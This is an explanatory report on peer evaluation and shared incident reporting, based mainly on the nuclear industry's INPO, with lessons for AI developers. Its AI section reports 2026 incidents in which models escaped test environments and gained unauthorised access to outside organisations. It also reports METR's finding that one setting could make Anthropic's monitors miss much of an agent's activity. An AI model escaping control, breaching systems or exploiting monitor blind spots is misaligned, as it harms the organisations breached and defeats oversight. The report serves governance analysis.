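# Independent peer evaluation and shared incident reporting among AI developers

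## What peer evaluation and shared incident reporting are

Peer evaluation is a structured review of one company's operations by people who do the same work at other companies. A joint body, usually funded by the companies, organises the visits. Peer evaluation is often paired with shared incident reporting, in which companies send accounts of accidents, faults and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) to a common pool. Analysts then pass the lessons on to all the other companies. People in the nuclear industry call this material "operating experience".

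The standard example of peer evaluation comes from the American nuclear industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and experts from each company began inspecting the others' plants. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's independent advisory board, describes this history in the Los Angeles Times. Shared incident reporting lets companies learn from each other's failures, including harmless ones. If a pump at one plant fails to start during a routine test and a backup pump takes over, nobody is harmed and outsiders would normally never hear of it. But if the operator reports the failure to the other companies, those that own the same pump can check theirs before a pump and its backup both fail.

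### Inspection, auditing and self-testing

Government inspection rests on legal power. The European Central Bank can inspect a bank on site without the bank's consent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says the bank must provide a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems during such an inspection.

In commercial auditing, a company hires a professional firm to check it against a standard, as listed companies do each year with their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an equivalent for AI, in which third parties with deep access to non-public information would assess developers' systems and practices and verify their safety claims.

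A company's own testing involves no outsiders. For example, an AI developer might give a new model hacking tasks before release and, if the model does well, train it to refuse such requests from the public.

A peer reviewer is an engineer from a competitor, whose own workplace will be reviewed in turn. The categories overlap. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, and more than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association became the first TÜV, the ancestor of a testing system that now covers cars and medical devices. Several of the AI arrangements also mix categories, because the reviewers come from small specialist organisations rather than rival developers.

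### Why competitors might agree

The usual explanation for why a company would let its rivals evaluate it is that the public, investors and regulators can't tell the companies in an industry apart very well, so one company's accident lowers their opinion of all of them. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," INPO's founding chairman said after Three Mile Island.

The best measurement of this effect comes from the chemical industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied 735 firms with chemical operations and 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. They compared the share prices of firms not at fault in the five days after each accident with the prices otherwise expected. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide facility in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. An average accident cost other firms in the same line of business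 about 0.3% of their share value before Bhopal and about 1.1% in the five years after it. The firm that had the accident lost about 1.4% on average over the whole period, so after Bhopal other firms lost nearly as much as the firm at fault typically did. Once the industry had launched Responsible Care, a joint code of conduct, other firms' losses became negligible.

These losses are small, and accidents explain only one or two percent of the variation in the share prices. Barnett and King don't take a position on whether losses of this size pushed the firms to act, and fear of another Bhopal probably mattered more. Still, the pattern fits the theory, which carries over to AI fairly naturally. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, argues in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies have become hostages of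 one another in the same way. He notes that American public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. But his case for AI is an analogy, without measurements like those for the chemical industry.

The other reason to cooperate is that a single company may run too few plants to see rare faults. Suppose that a dangerous fault occurs on average once every 100 plant-years. A company with two plants accumulates 20 plant-years in a decade and should expect 0.2 such faults, so its chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. A pool of 100 plants should expect ten in the same decade, and its chance of seeing none is about 1 in 20,000. A small operator therefore has to learn almost everything it can about this fault from others. The calculation assumes that the plants are similar enough for the lessons to transfer and that people report honestly, and both assumptions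 can fail.

### What pulls the other way

Trade secrets are the obvious obstacle. Charnock and colleagues point out that visitors who work inside an AI company may overhear conversations or notice systems outside the scope of their review. They may also pick up tacit knowledge, such as how the engineers approach a security problem, which the company can't redact. This is more worrying when the visitor works for a competitor. For this reason, Victor, who admires the nuclear system, doubts that AI companies will lend out their key employees. Governments have faced the same problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The study found that the two sides needed more trust when the technology was more complex, since each risked exposing sensitive information.

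Candid written findings also create legal risk because they can become evidence. A federal court, for example, ordered Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems. Wagner argues in *Commons Ignorance* that environmental law encourages firms to stay silent by subjecting them to additional regulation when they investigate the harm they may be causing. Charnock and colleagues warn that under a voluntary scheme, companies that let evaluators in take on reputational and legal risk, while those that refuse avoid it.

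Firms can also free-ride. Barnett and King found that a firm's membership of Responsible Care reduced the damage its accidents did to other firms, and that members gained no more of this protection than non-members. A firm could therefore stay out, avoid the costs and still get much of the benefit. In many industries, antitrust law also stops a central body from controlling and punishing its members, so a joint organisation has few ways to deal with members that shirk.

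The wish to look safe is harder to handle, because it can pass for cooperation. Developers who share a reputation benefit from reassuring the public whether or not anything became safer. Barnett and King cite earlier studies in which Responsible Care members did not cut their pollution faster than outsiders, although the industry still benefited from the programme. Bhardwaj concedes that industry-led governance can turn into a cartel or public-relations theatre, and he thinks it works only with public authority behind it. Among the reassurances that developers might want, Charnock and colleagues mention an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw from a review before the evaluators publish. A developer with that right could allow flattering reviews to be published and withdraw from the others.

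### Independence of money, career and publication

People who call a reviewer "independent" can mean quite different things by it.

Financial independence means that the reviewer's income does not depend on the verdict. Koivula and Tlaie list some ways to lose it: a single client may supply most of an assessor's work, or an assessor may own shares in the company under review. Share ownership is a current problem in AI, where some of the best assessors used to work for the developers and often cannot sell their stock for years. The classic warning is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Letting a company choose its reviewer does similar damage. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recall in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that, before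 the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one credit rating agency could go to another. They see the same arrangement in AI today, since developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

Career independence means that the reviewer neither comes from the company under review nor hopes to work there. American law makes certain senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised. Peer evaluation is hard to reconcile with rules like this because it often relies on seconded reviewers, employees whom a company lends to the joint body and who later return. The arrangement is partly meant to let them bring back what they learned.

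Independence of publication, or editorial independence, is the evaluator's right to decide what to conclude and publish without the developer's approval. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, has published reports on unreleased models independently of the developers. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact sensitive details, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

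A reviewer can be independent in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a university group funded by a public grant may have signed an agreement that forbids it from publishing. A charity that takes no money from developers may employ people who hope to work for one soon.

### Why the experts are rarely independent

It is hard to demand all three in AI because qualified outsiders are scarce. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, and they report a concern that people who share friends and schools of thought will also share blind spots. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that the academics who remain depend on companies for computing power.

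Training more outsiders would help up to a point, but some of the relevant knowledge exists only inside the company. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, it found that changing a single setting could make the monitors likely to miss much of an AI agent's activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Experts who leave the industry to be independent keep this kind of knowledge for a while, but then fall behind. Victor thinks an independent review by people who don't know what they are looking for can be worse than none.

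Peer evaluation is a compromise on independence. An engineer from a rival company knows the work and owes nothing to the host company, but belongs to the same industry, and the host's staff may inspect the engineer's own plant next year. Such reviewers would probably be frank in private but say little in public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that formal standards call for independent review in general terms but give little guidance on how to secure it.

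### Why AI developers took this up in 2026

Peer evaluation and shared incident reporting became urgent for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, after a run of AI incidents in the summer of 2026. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its developer authorised. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and in August news reports described a similar breach by a Meta model. Charnock and colleagues attribute both the Anthropic and the Meta cases to misconfigured test environments, the kind of repeated fault that shared reporting is meant to catch. In September the chief executives of Anthropic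 and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Later that month executives of six companies signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). NPR also found that evaluators have no uniform rules and face a power imbalance and possible conflicts of interest. Illinois had already passed a law in July that requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly third-party audits from 2028.

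### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

The same five questions apply to a nuclear plant and to an AI laboratory.

1. Who chooses and pays the reviewers? The companies can supply the money without picking the reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues propose a separate fund that would collect fees from companies and assign the evaluators itself.
2. Where do the reviewers work before and after? The answer shows whose goodwill they need, and also whether they are likely to understand what they are looking at.
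3. What may they see? Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk work, and they want the developer to give a reason for each refusal.
4. Who receives the findings? Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to the company and an oversight body, and a short statement to the public. Standards bodies would get anonymous patterns drawn from many reviews. This last step needs de-identification, the removal of whatever would reveal the person or company a report came from.
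5. What follows a bad finding? The evaluators may have no formal route for a serious concern, or they may be able to take it to a senior safety employee, the board or a government body. It also matters whether anyone checks afterwards that the company fixed the fault, and whether anyone can make it do so.

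## How American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants

On 28 March 1979, part of the fuel melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. President Carter appointed a commission to find out why. Its first recommendation to the nuclear companies was that they "set and police" their own standards, as well as obeying stricter government rules. By December the companies had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit now based in Atlanta.

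Until then, nuclear companies had mostly kept to themselves. Officials told Joseph Rees, who wrote the well-known INPO history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), that each utility used to behave like an "island unto itself". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO after the 2010 spill as a possible model for oil companies, and its account draws on Rees's book.

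The companies shared financial risk as well as a reputation. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if one reactor does more damage than its own insurance covers, the owners of the other reactors must contribute. Jack Devanney, a blogger and fierce critic of nuclear regulation, calls this a "suicide pact". He thinks it explains why the industry set up INPO so quickly when no law required it.

INPO answers to the companies it inspects. Its board consists of those companies' chief executives and INPO's own, and the board elects INPO's president. Members' dues supply most of its budget of about $110 million a year, and each company pays according to how many sites and reactors it has. INPO describes these arrangements in a chapter of *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, published in May 2026. An advisory council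 of 10 to 15 outsiders comments on INPO's work but doesn't govern it. However, INPO picks the review teams, so a plant can't choose its own reviewers, and a company that dislikes its grade has no rival body to turn to.

### One evaluation from start to finish

INPO visits each American plant about every two years, currently alternating between a full peer review and a smaller visit. A full review involves 18 to 25 people and also meets the requirements of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, INPO's international counterpart. The smaller visit starts with a core team of four, and INPO adds people if the plant has been doing badly.

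The Deepwater Horizon commission described a typical INPO inspection team of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, and another third were reviewers on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers on loan from utilities for that one visit, who could not come from the company under review. So roughly two thirds of the team had utility jobs to return to. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the host company also provides a few people to work alongside the visitors.

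INPO relies heavily on borrowed staff. It has about 305 permanent employees, borrows enough people to bring the total to around 375, and expected utilities to lend it another 650 for short assignments in 2025. INPO also lends its own staff to utilities. Jeff Place, an INPO executive interviewed in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), worked at four nuclear stations before he joined INPO, which later lent him to a utility as a vice president. INPO matches the industry's salaries, which government agencies usually can't afford to do, so that its permanent inspectors know as much as the people they inspect.

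The team spends its first two weeks studying data the plant has sent. Some members may visit earlier, for example when the plant is shut down for refueling and the staff are busiest. They also watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies, because real ones are too rare to be used to evaluate the crews.

The team then spends two weeks on site, comparing the plant with written "performance objectives and criteria" that INPO develops with its members. The criteria cover 15 areas, some of which, such as leadership and equipment upkeep, span several departments. They broadly describe a well-run plant and often go beyond legal requirements. For example, an NRC inspector might check that the staff tested a valve on schedule, while an INPO evaluator might ask why the same valve keeps failing and why people have stopped complaining about it. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want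 plants to treat completing them as the goal.

The team takes about another week to write its report, and may then spend a week reviewing it with INPO's president. At a closing meeting, the utility's chief executive hears the plant's strengths, its "areas for improvement" and its overall grade. The team often adds impressions that it can't yet support with evidence, such as a feeling that the managers have become complacent. These impressions are meant to help the company catch problems before they show up in the plant's performance, and a team would be unlikely to include them in a document that the public could read.

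INPO grades plants from 1, the best, to 5, which means the plant's margin of safety has shrunk substantially. The grades grew out of a 1983 meeting where INPO gave each chief executive a set of indicators about their plants, including a judgement of overall performance. The executives wanted to know more precisely where they stood, so INPO began to give an assessment after every evaluation and later turned it into a number. Around 2010, about 40% of plants had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15%, or roughly seven to ten of the country's 66 sites, had a 3 or a 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

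The company must reply in writing with the repairs and changes it intends to make, and the next team checks whether they worked. Since 2014, INPO has also followed data from every plant continuously during the two years between inspections, and each of its monitoring leaders watches about six plants and talks to their managers. Place told Gallier that just under 70% of plants were in the category that needs the least attention.

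### Why a private grade carries weight

Every year, usually in November, INPO holds a conference for the industry's leaders. INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and shows them the grade of every site. There were 26 chief executives when the Deepwater Horizon commission described the meeting. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, written by consultants, describes the list they see as a forced ranking from best to worst. An executive whose plant has a grade of 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a grade of 1, which a former utility executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

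A chief executive finds it harder to dismiss a bad inspection report in front of 25 other executives who understand the business and would suffer if the plant had an accident. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear station but was less sure about two of its coal units. The other executives also help, often by offering to lend people to a plant in trouble.

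INPO's grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. The utilities insure their plants against damage, contamination and interruptions through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company, so they cover one another's losses. The insurer reviews INPO's assessments and charges less for plants with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would replace INPO's oversight with something equally good. None had ever tried, and the Deepwater Horizon commission expected that if one did, the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling its cover.

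INPO's sanctions are fairly mild by comparison. If a company ignores it, INPO's chief executive talks to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the company's board. INPO can also call the company before INPO's board and, as a last resort, suspend its membership, which it had never needed to do as of 2007. Suspension would hurt mainly by making insurance harder to get.

Only the NRC can legally order a plant to shut down. The commission wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO would have to achieve this through persuasion. INPO and the NRC meet regularly to discuss trends. If INPO's inspectors find a breach of federal rules, they tell the utility first, then make sure the NRC learns of it if the utility doesn't report it. A company therefore gains nothing by failing to report a violation that its peers' inspectors have already found, though it does gain by concealing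 one from them.

The NRC relies directly on INPO's system in one area, the training of plant staff. A separate accrediting board decides whether a plant's training programmes meet the standard, and the NRC accepts accreditation as meeting its own training rule. Five members decide each case, and three must come from outside the nuclear utilities, whereas no outside majority decides the plant grades.

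### Peach Bottom

The case that made INPO's reputation began in December 1984, when its inspectors reported widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO found the answers from the owner, Philadelphia Electric, inadequate, so it scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent letters expressing its concern. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, INPO's concerns prompted the order.

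Philadelphia Electric then wrote a recovery plan so that it could restart the plant. INPO assembled an industry panel to review the plan, and the panel condemned it as seriously flawed. INPO criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to the commission's account, this was when other utilities learned that INPO had power over them.

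But private pressure alone hadn't worked. For more than two years between the first report and the shutdown, the managers knew what INPO thought of them and kept running the plant. INPO's criticism became decisive after the NRC had closed the plant, when the company was losing output every day and needed permission to restart. INPO still contributed a great deal. It found the problem early, and its panel could judge a competitor's management unfit with a knowledge of the job that a government agency might have struggled to match. Peach Bottom is therefore good evidence for peer evaluation backed by a regulator, but much weaker evidence for peer evaluation alone.

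### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the pressure. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor.

The corrosion had developed over several years. INPO visits plants about every two years, so its evaluators were probably at Davis-Besse during that time. NRC inspectors missed the corrosion too. The danger was not new. INPO acknowledges that leaks of this kind had caused notable events since the early 1980s, some involving corrosion, and that both it and the NRC had increased their oversight as a result.

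INPO blamed the plant's safety culture, the values and habits meant to put safety first. It told every American plant to discuss the case with its managers, examine its own attitude to safety and investigate any unexplained abnormal readings. In 2003 it began special visits to look for leaks and corrosion. In 2004 it published principles on safety culture, which it added to the evaluation criteria the next year.

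These were sensible repairs, but they leave open why the earlier evaluations hadn't prevented the damage. INPO doesn't publish its grades, so outsiders can't easily tell whether its evaluators missed a decline or noticed it and failed to get it fixed. If they missed it, the cause may be the same experience that makes peer reviewers useful. Engineers who have put up with small leaks at their own plants may not find them alarming at someone else's.

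### How much of the improvement was due to INPO

American nuclear plants became far more reliable after 1979. According to INPO's 2007 account, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it would have produced by running at full power all year. By 2007 the median was above 91%, a gain equal to about 100 days of full output per year. A typical plant went from six automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, and both workers' radiation exposure and the rate of industrial accidents fell by a factor of seven.

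INPO probably deserves some of the credit. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effect on the country's reactors and attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to its work. Rees's book, a history of how the system came to influence the companies, helps to explain why executives listened, but it can't show how many of the 100 days came from INPO.

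INPO's effect is hard to measure because every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since the beginning, which leaves no non-members for comparison. Research on Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, could compare members with firms that had stayed out. For nuclear power, the only possible comparison is between the periods before and after INPO was founded, and a great deal else changed over that time.

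Regulation changed at almost the same time, and NRC papers describe some of the new rules (Dircks 1984). By June 1981 every operating plant had to have a technical adviser on shift, whose duties included studying what had gone wrong at other plants. New plants also needed an on-site safety group of at least five full-time engineers who reported to someone at head office. Rules like these might have reduced shutdowns even without INPO.

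From the late 1990s, many utilities also sold their plants to companies that ran large fleets of reactors and earned the market price for their electricity, so the new owners lost revenue every day a reactor was down. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Going from six shutdowns a year to none would therefore save a plant about $60 million a year, which gives its owner a strong reason to prevent them even without a peer group. Devanney thinks INPO did a lot of good, but attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to demand for electricity catching up after the industry had built too many plants.

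The effect of insurance is even harder to separate from INPO's, because the insurer uses INPO's assessments to set premiums. If a manager repairs a pump to get a better grade and so a lower premium, it makes little sense to ask whether INPO or the insurer caused the repair. A model can divide the credit only by assuming how these pressures combine. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a plant can run reliably for years while its reactor lid corrodes.

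People who know both systems tend to rate INPO highly. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's evaluations are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He is well placed to compare them, but he isn't a detached witness. Earlier items that appear with Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) report that he had been an executive at a nuclear utility since 2021 and was on loan to INPO from June 2024, before he returned to the NRC. Anyone who understands INPO's evaluations from the inside is likely to have a similar connection.

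### Secrecy and the case for it

INPO's members are not allowed to give evaluation reports to outsiders, and they try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. The public can't find out a nearby plant's grade, but the chief executives, the plant's managers and the insurer can see the grades and act on them.

Campaigners objected early on. In January 1984 Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked the NRC for its documents about INPO under the Freedom of Information Act. Dircks, replying for the NRC in September, released most of them but withheld 18 in whole or in part, including a set of INPO's evaluation reports. He adopted INPO's own argument for keeping the evaluations from the public, citing a letter from Zack Pate, who later headed INPO.

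INPO argues that evaluators depend on what people tell them. A shift supervisor may admit to a visiting engineer that the crew skips a tedious check at night, but is much less likely to do so if the admission could end up in a newspaper or a courtroom. Plant managers would also argue over the wording of every finding, as they do with regulators, and evaluators might soften their reports to avoid disputes. This argument is persuasive. For example, teams would probably stop sharing blunt, unproven impressions at the closing meeting if evaluations were published.

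But that is a better argument for keeping interviews secret than for keeping every grade secret forever. Publishing grades from ten years ago, for example, would not expose any supervisor, and it would let outsiders check whether the plants that INPO rated highly went on to do well. Companies would still have some reason to fear this, because old grades could embarrass them or help someone suing them. But outsiders now have to rely on INPO's own account of its performance.

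INPO's statements are sometimes hard to interpret. By 2030 it wants to halve the number of "consequential events", its term for the precursors of more serious ones. In the chapter it wrote for the NRC, dated January 2025, it called this goal "challenging" and described a rise in emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024. A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual targets for these events every year. Both statements may well be true, if the early targets were easy or the last year was a good one, but an outsider can't tell without the data.

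The other long-standing complaint is that the industry funds INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has asked whether INPO can therefore be impartial, and has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants without enough rigour and scepticism. Devanney, by contrast, believes that INPO, as a monopoly, has become bloated and obsessed with paperwork. He also believes that the large utilities control it and have little interest in welcoming new competitors. He would have inspectors report directly to the insurers and let plants choose among inspection firms that the insurers accept.

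Insurers would have a clear reason to want the truth, because they pay for accidents. Letting plants choose their inspector is riskier, since they could look for a lenient one, as banks once looked for a lenient credit rating agency. An insurer would have to monitor its list of approved inspectors carefully. INPO's monopoly has real drawbacks, but it prevents a plant from seeking a better grade from another inspector.

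### The newcomers of 2026

For more than 40 years every operator belonged to INPO, so nobody could see what would happen if some stayed out. By 2026 dozens of new companies, many with founders from Silicon Valley, were planning small or unconventional reactors. Camacho found in April that only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join it within the year. Three others said they might eventually join some INPO programme, and the remaining four did not reply or did not say.

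The companies have fair reasons to wait. INPO built its methods around large conventional plants. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Many of the companies have designs but no plant to evaluate. They also worry about their trade secrets, Place told Gallier, and INPO has been negotiating non-disclosure agreements with some of them to make talks possible. Older utilities had fewer secrets to protect from one another because they mostly ran similar reactors bought from the same few manufacturers.

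Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, told Camacho more bluntly that these companies are businesses and question any expense that doesn't add directly to profit. Newcomers haven't seen INPO make a plant more reliable, so it looks to them like more bureaucracy. They can also free-ride on the public trust that the older companies have built.

The first exception came in July, when INPO accepted TerraPower, which Nuclear News described as the first advanced reactor company to join. INPO already knew TerraPower through the supplier programme. Place expects others to follow as their projects advance. By April INPO had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with another five, though it had not spoken to some of the companies in the pilot programme.

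The pattern suggests that INPO membership was never as voluntary as it looked. A utility with a running plant needs insurance and trained staff whom the NRC will accept, and in practice it needs INPO for both. A start-up that has only a design needs neither yet, and the Department of Energy can authorise the pilot reactors without the usual NRC licence. If the start-ups join once they have to insure a commercial plant, they will have refused mostly because they didn't need INPO yet. If insurers and regulators accept something less than INPO membership for small reactors, some may never join.

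This matters more because the NRC plans to reduce inspections at power plants. Camacho reports that Nieh has defended the reduction by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That may be reasonable for companies that INPO has inspected for decades, but it offers no reassurance about those it has never inspected. Even at the older plants, INPO would have to do more of the work while the NRC, which gave INPO's criticism force at Peach Bottom, did less.

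## How nuclear operators share reports of events across companies and countries

INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses from every American plant and shares the lessons. The industry needed this because a milder version of the Three Mile Island accident had happened earlier at another plant.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where workers found the corroded reactor lid in 2002. The valve sits on top of the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, and lets out steam when the pressure gets too high. If it stays open, the pressure keeps falling and water around the fuel starts to boil. The steam pushes water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge there shows plenty of water even as the system is running out. The operators relied on the gauge and cut back the emergency pumps that were adding water. After about 20 minutes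 they realised the valve was open, and they closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the event did no serious harm.

Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A control panel light showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. They too cut back the emergency pumps, and in the first 100 minutes the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity. If they had left the pumps running, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience.

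Several people had seen the danger by then. In early 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned his colleagues that the Davis-Besse event could have damaged the fuel if the reactor had been at full power, and he proposed new instructions for operators. Another department worried that the instructions might cause a different problem, and nobody settled the matter before the accident. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, had separately worked out why the gauge could mislead people. The NRC had investigated Davis-Besse, and one of its officials had pointed out the likely mistake. But no one had the job of telling the other plants. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* includes a first-person account of watching the television news that weekend and being unable to believe that Three Mile Island didn't know about Davis-Besse.

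### What happens to a report

Some time before 2007, an American plant found score marks on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, which supplies power if the plant loses its connection to the grid. The damage could have stopped the generator from working. The plant told other plants, and some inspected their own generators before anything broke.

In its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO describes how it would handle such a report today. The plant enters the fault in a database that all members can search. For the most urgent reports, it must file a first version within six working days, and for the next most urgent, within about a month. For routine reports, it has 90 days to file a complete version. INPO's staff screen the report, tag it by subject and analyse how serious the problem is. If the problem could affect many plants,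 they write an event report for the whole industry.

These event reports come in four levels. Level 4 reports describe trends, such as a growing number of failures in one kind of equipment, and Level 3 reports announce important events and their lessons. Neither kind contains recommendations, but members are supposed to read both and act where appropriate. Level 2 reports cover problems that affect safety or reliability at many plants, even if they haven't yet caused a significant event. Level 1 reports cover significant events, critical issues and adverse trends. Members must act on the recommendations in Level 1 and Level 2 reports, which INPO treats as new industry standards.

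INPO's next evaluation team checks whether the plant's response worked. On one such visit, according to INPO's 2007 account, a team reviewing a plant's response to earlier recommendations found a transformer problem that would probably have led to a catastrophic failure. These checks make it harder for a busy manager to file a bulletin and forget it, because visitors will ask about it within two years.

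The grading matters because there are so many reports to read. In 2007 American plants were submitting more than 2,000 a year, or 30 to 40 per station, typically within 50 days of the event. For each report a station wrote, it could read more than 50 from other stations. INPO also prepares short briefings on particular jobs, so that crews can hear what went wrong for others before they start.

INPO members can read about one another's equipment failures, but INPO keeps each plant's evaluation findings confidential, along with records of individual workers' performance and data on costs and power sales. Members may use what they learn only to improve nuclear operations, not to gain a commercial advantage. This arrangement survived the deregulation of electricity markets, which made some of the companies direct competitors. It probably helps that a report of a scratched cylinder in a rival's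 diesel generator gives a utility a reason to check its own generators but little commercial advantage.

Manufacturers can take part too, through a separate programme that had 18 companies in 2007. Their participation addresses part of what went wrong after 1977, when the manufacturer knew more than its customers did. It also lets INPO ask manufacturers for repairs that a plant can't make alone. When emergency shutdowns increased in 2024, INPO traced the equipment failures to four systems, including turbine generators and main transformers, and concluded that head offices and suppliers would have to help fix them.

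### Does the reporting prevent accidents?

The faults in the diesel generators and the transformer are examples of problems caught in time. INPO also credits its compulsory recommendations with reversing several adverse trends. In 2014, for example, it issued a Level 1 report after a rise in significant events involving engineering, and it says performance began to improve immediately.

Improvement after one of these INPO reports is weaker evidence that the report helped than it may seem, because INPO issues them after a bad run, and some bad runs would have ended anyway. Between 1999 and 2003, unplanned shutdowns caused by main generators rose from about two a year to about five industry-wide. If the underlying rate had stayed at two, chance alone would still produce five or more in roughly one year out of 19. INPO also watches many kinds of equipment, which makes it more likely that at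 least one will have such a year by chance. INPO began sending teams to inspect generators in 2004, stopped once performance improved, and resumed monitoring in 2016 when some of the generators' support systems became less reliable. Plants may have taken better care of their generators while INPO was paying attention, or the numbers may simply go up and down.

A report also doesn't help much if its readers think it describes someone else's problem. In 1977 the other plants hadn't heard about the stuck valve. Before 2002 the industry knew about corrosive leaks, but Davis-Besse didn't apply that knowledge to the evidence its own staff could see, a failure that is harder to fix with a database.

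### Critical Mass v. NRC

INPO's argument for secrecy went to court because INPO shares some of its reports with the NRC, and anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, the energy arm of Public Citizen, asked the NRC for a series of INPO reports on the construction and operation of nuclear plants. INPO had compiled the reports from candid comments by plant employees, according to ELR's legal summary, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). It had given them to the NRC on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent, according to Susie Cowen's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The NRC refused the request, and the resulting lawsuit lasted years.

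The NRC relied on Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information. Since a 1974 case about national parks, courts had usually let an agency withhold such material only if there was evidence that publication would make it harder for the government to obtain information in future or would damage the company's competitive position. Competitive damage would have been awkward to argue, since INPO exists to share lessons among competing companies, and this case depended on whether publication would make information harder to obtain.

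The NRC won in the trial court in 1986, but an appeals court reversed the decision the next year in an opinion by Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice. Because the NRC had the legal power to demand this kind of information, it could hardly argue that it would lose the information altogether. It had to show that people would write less useful reports if the public could read them, and the appeals court wanted evidence of exactly how the quality would suffer.

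INPO then joined the case, and in 1990 the trial court again ruled for secrecy. This time it accepted the argument that publication would create "antagonism" and so make the NRC less efficient and effective, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991). A second appeals panel rejected that argument too, but two of its three judges suggested that the full court should reconsider the test itself, and the government asked the full court to do so.

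In August 1992 the full court ruled seven to four for the NRC, in an opinion by Judge James Buckley. The court kept the old test for information that a company must give the government, but created one that was much easier to meet for information that a company provides voluntarily. An agency may withhold voluntary information if the company does not normally make that kind of information public. INPO never released its reports to the public, so they met the new test, and the NRC no longer had to prove that publishing them would do harm.

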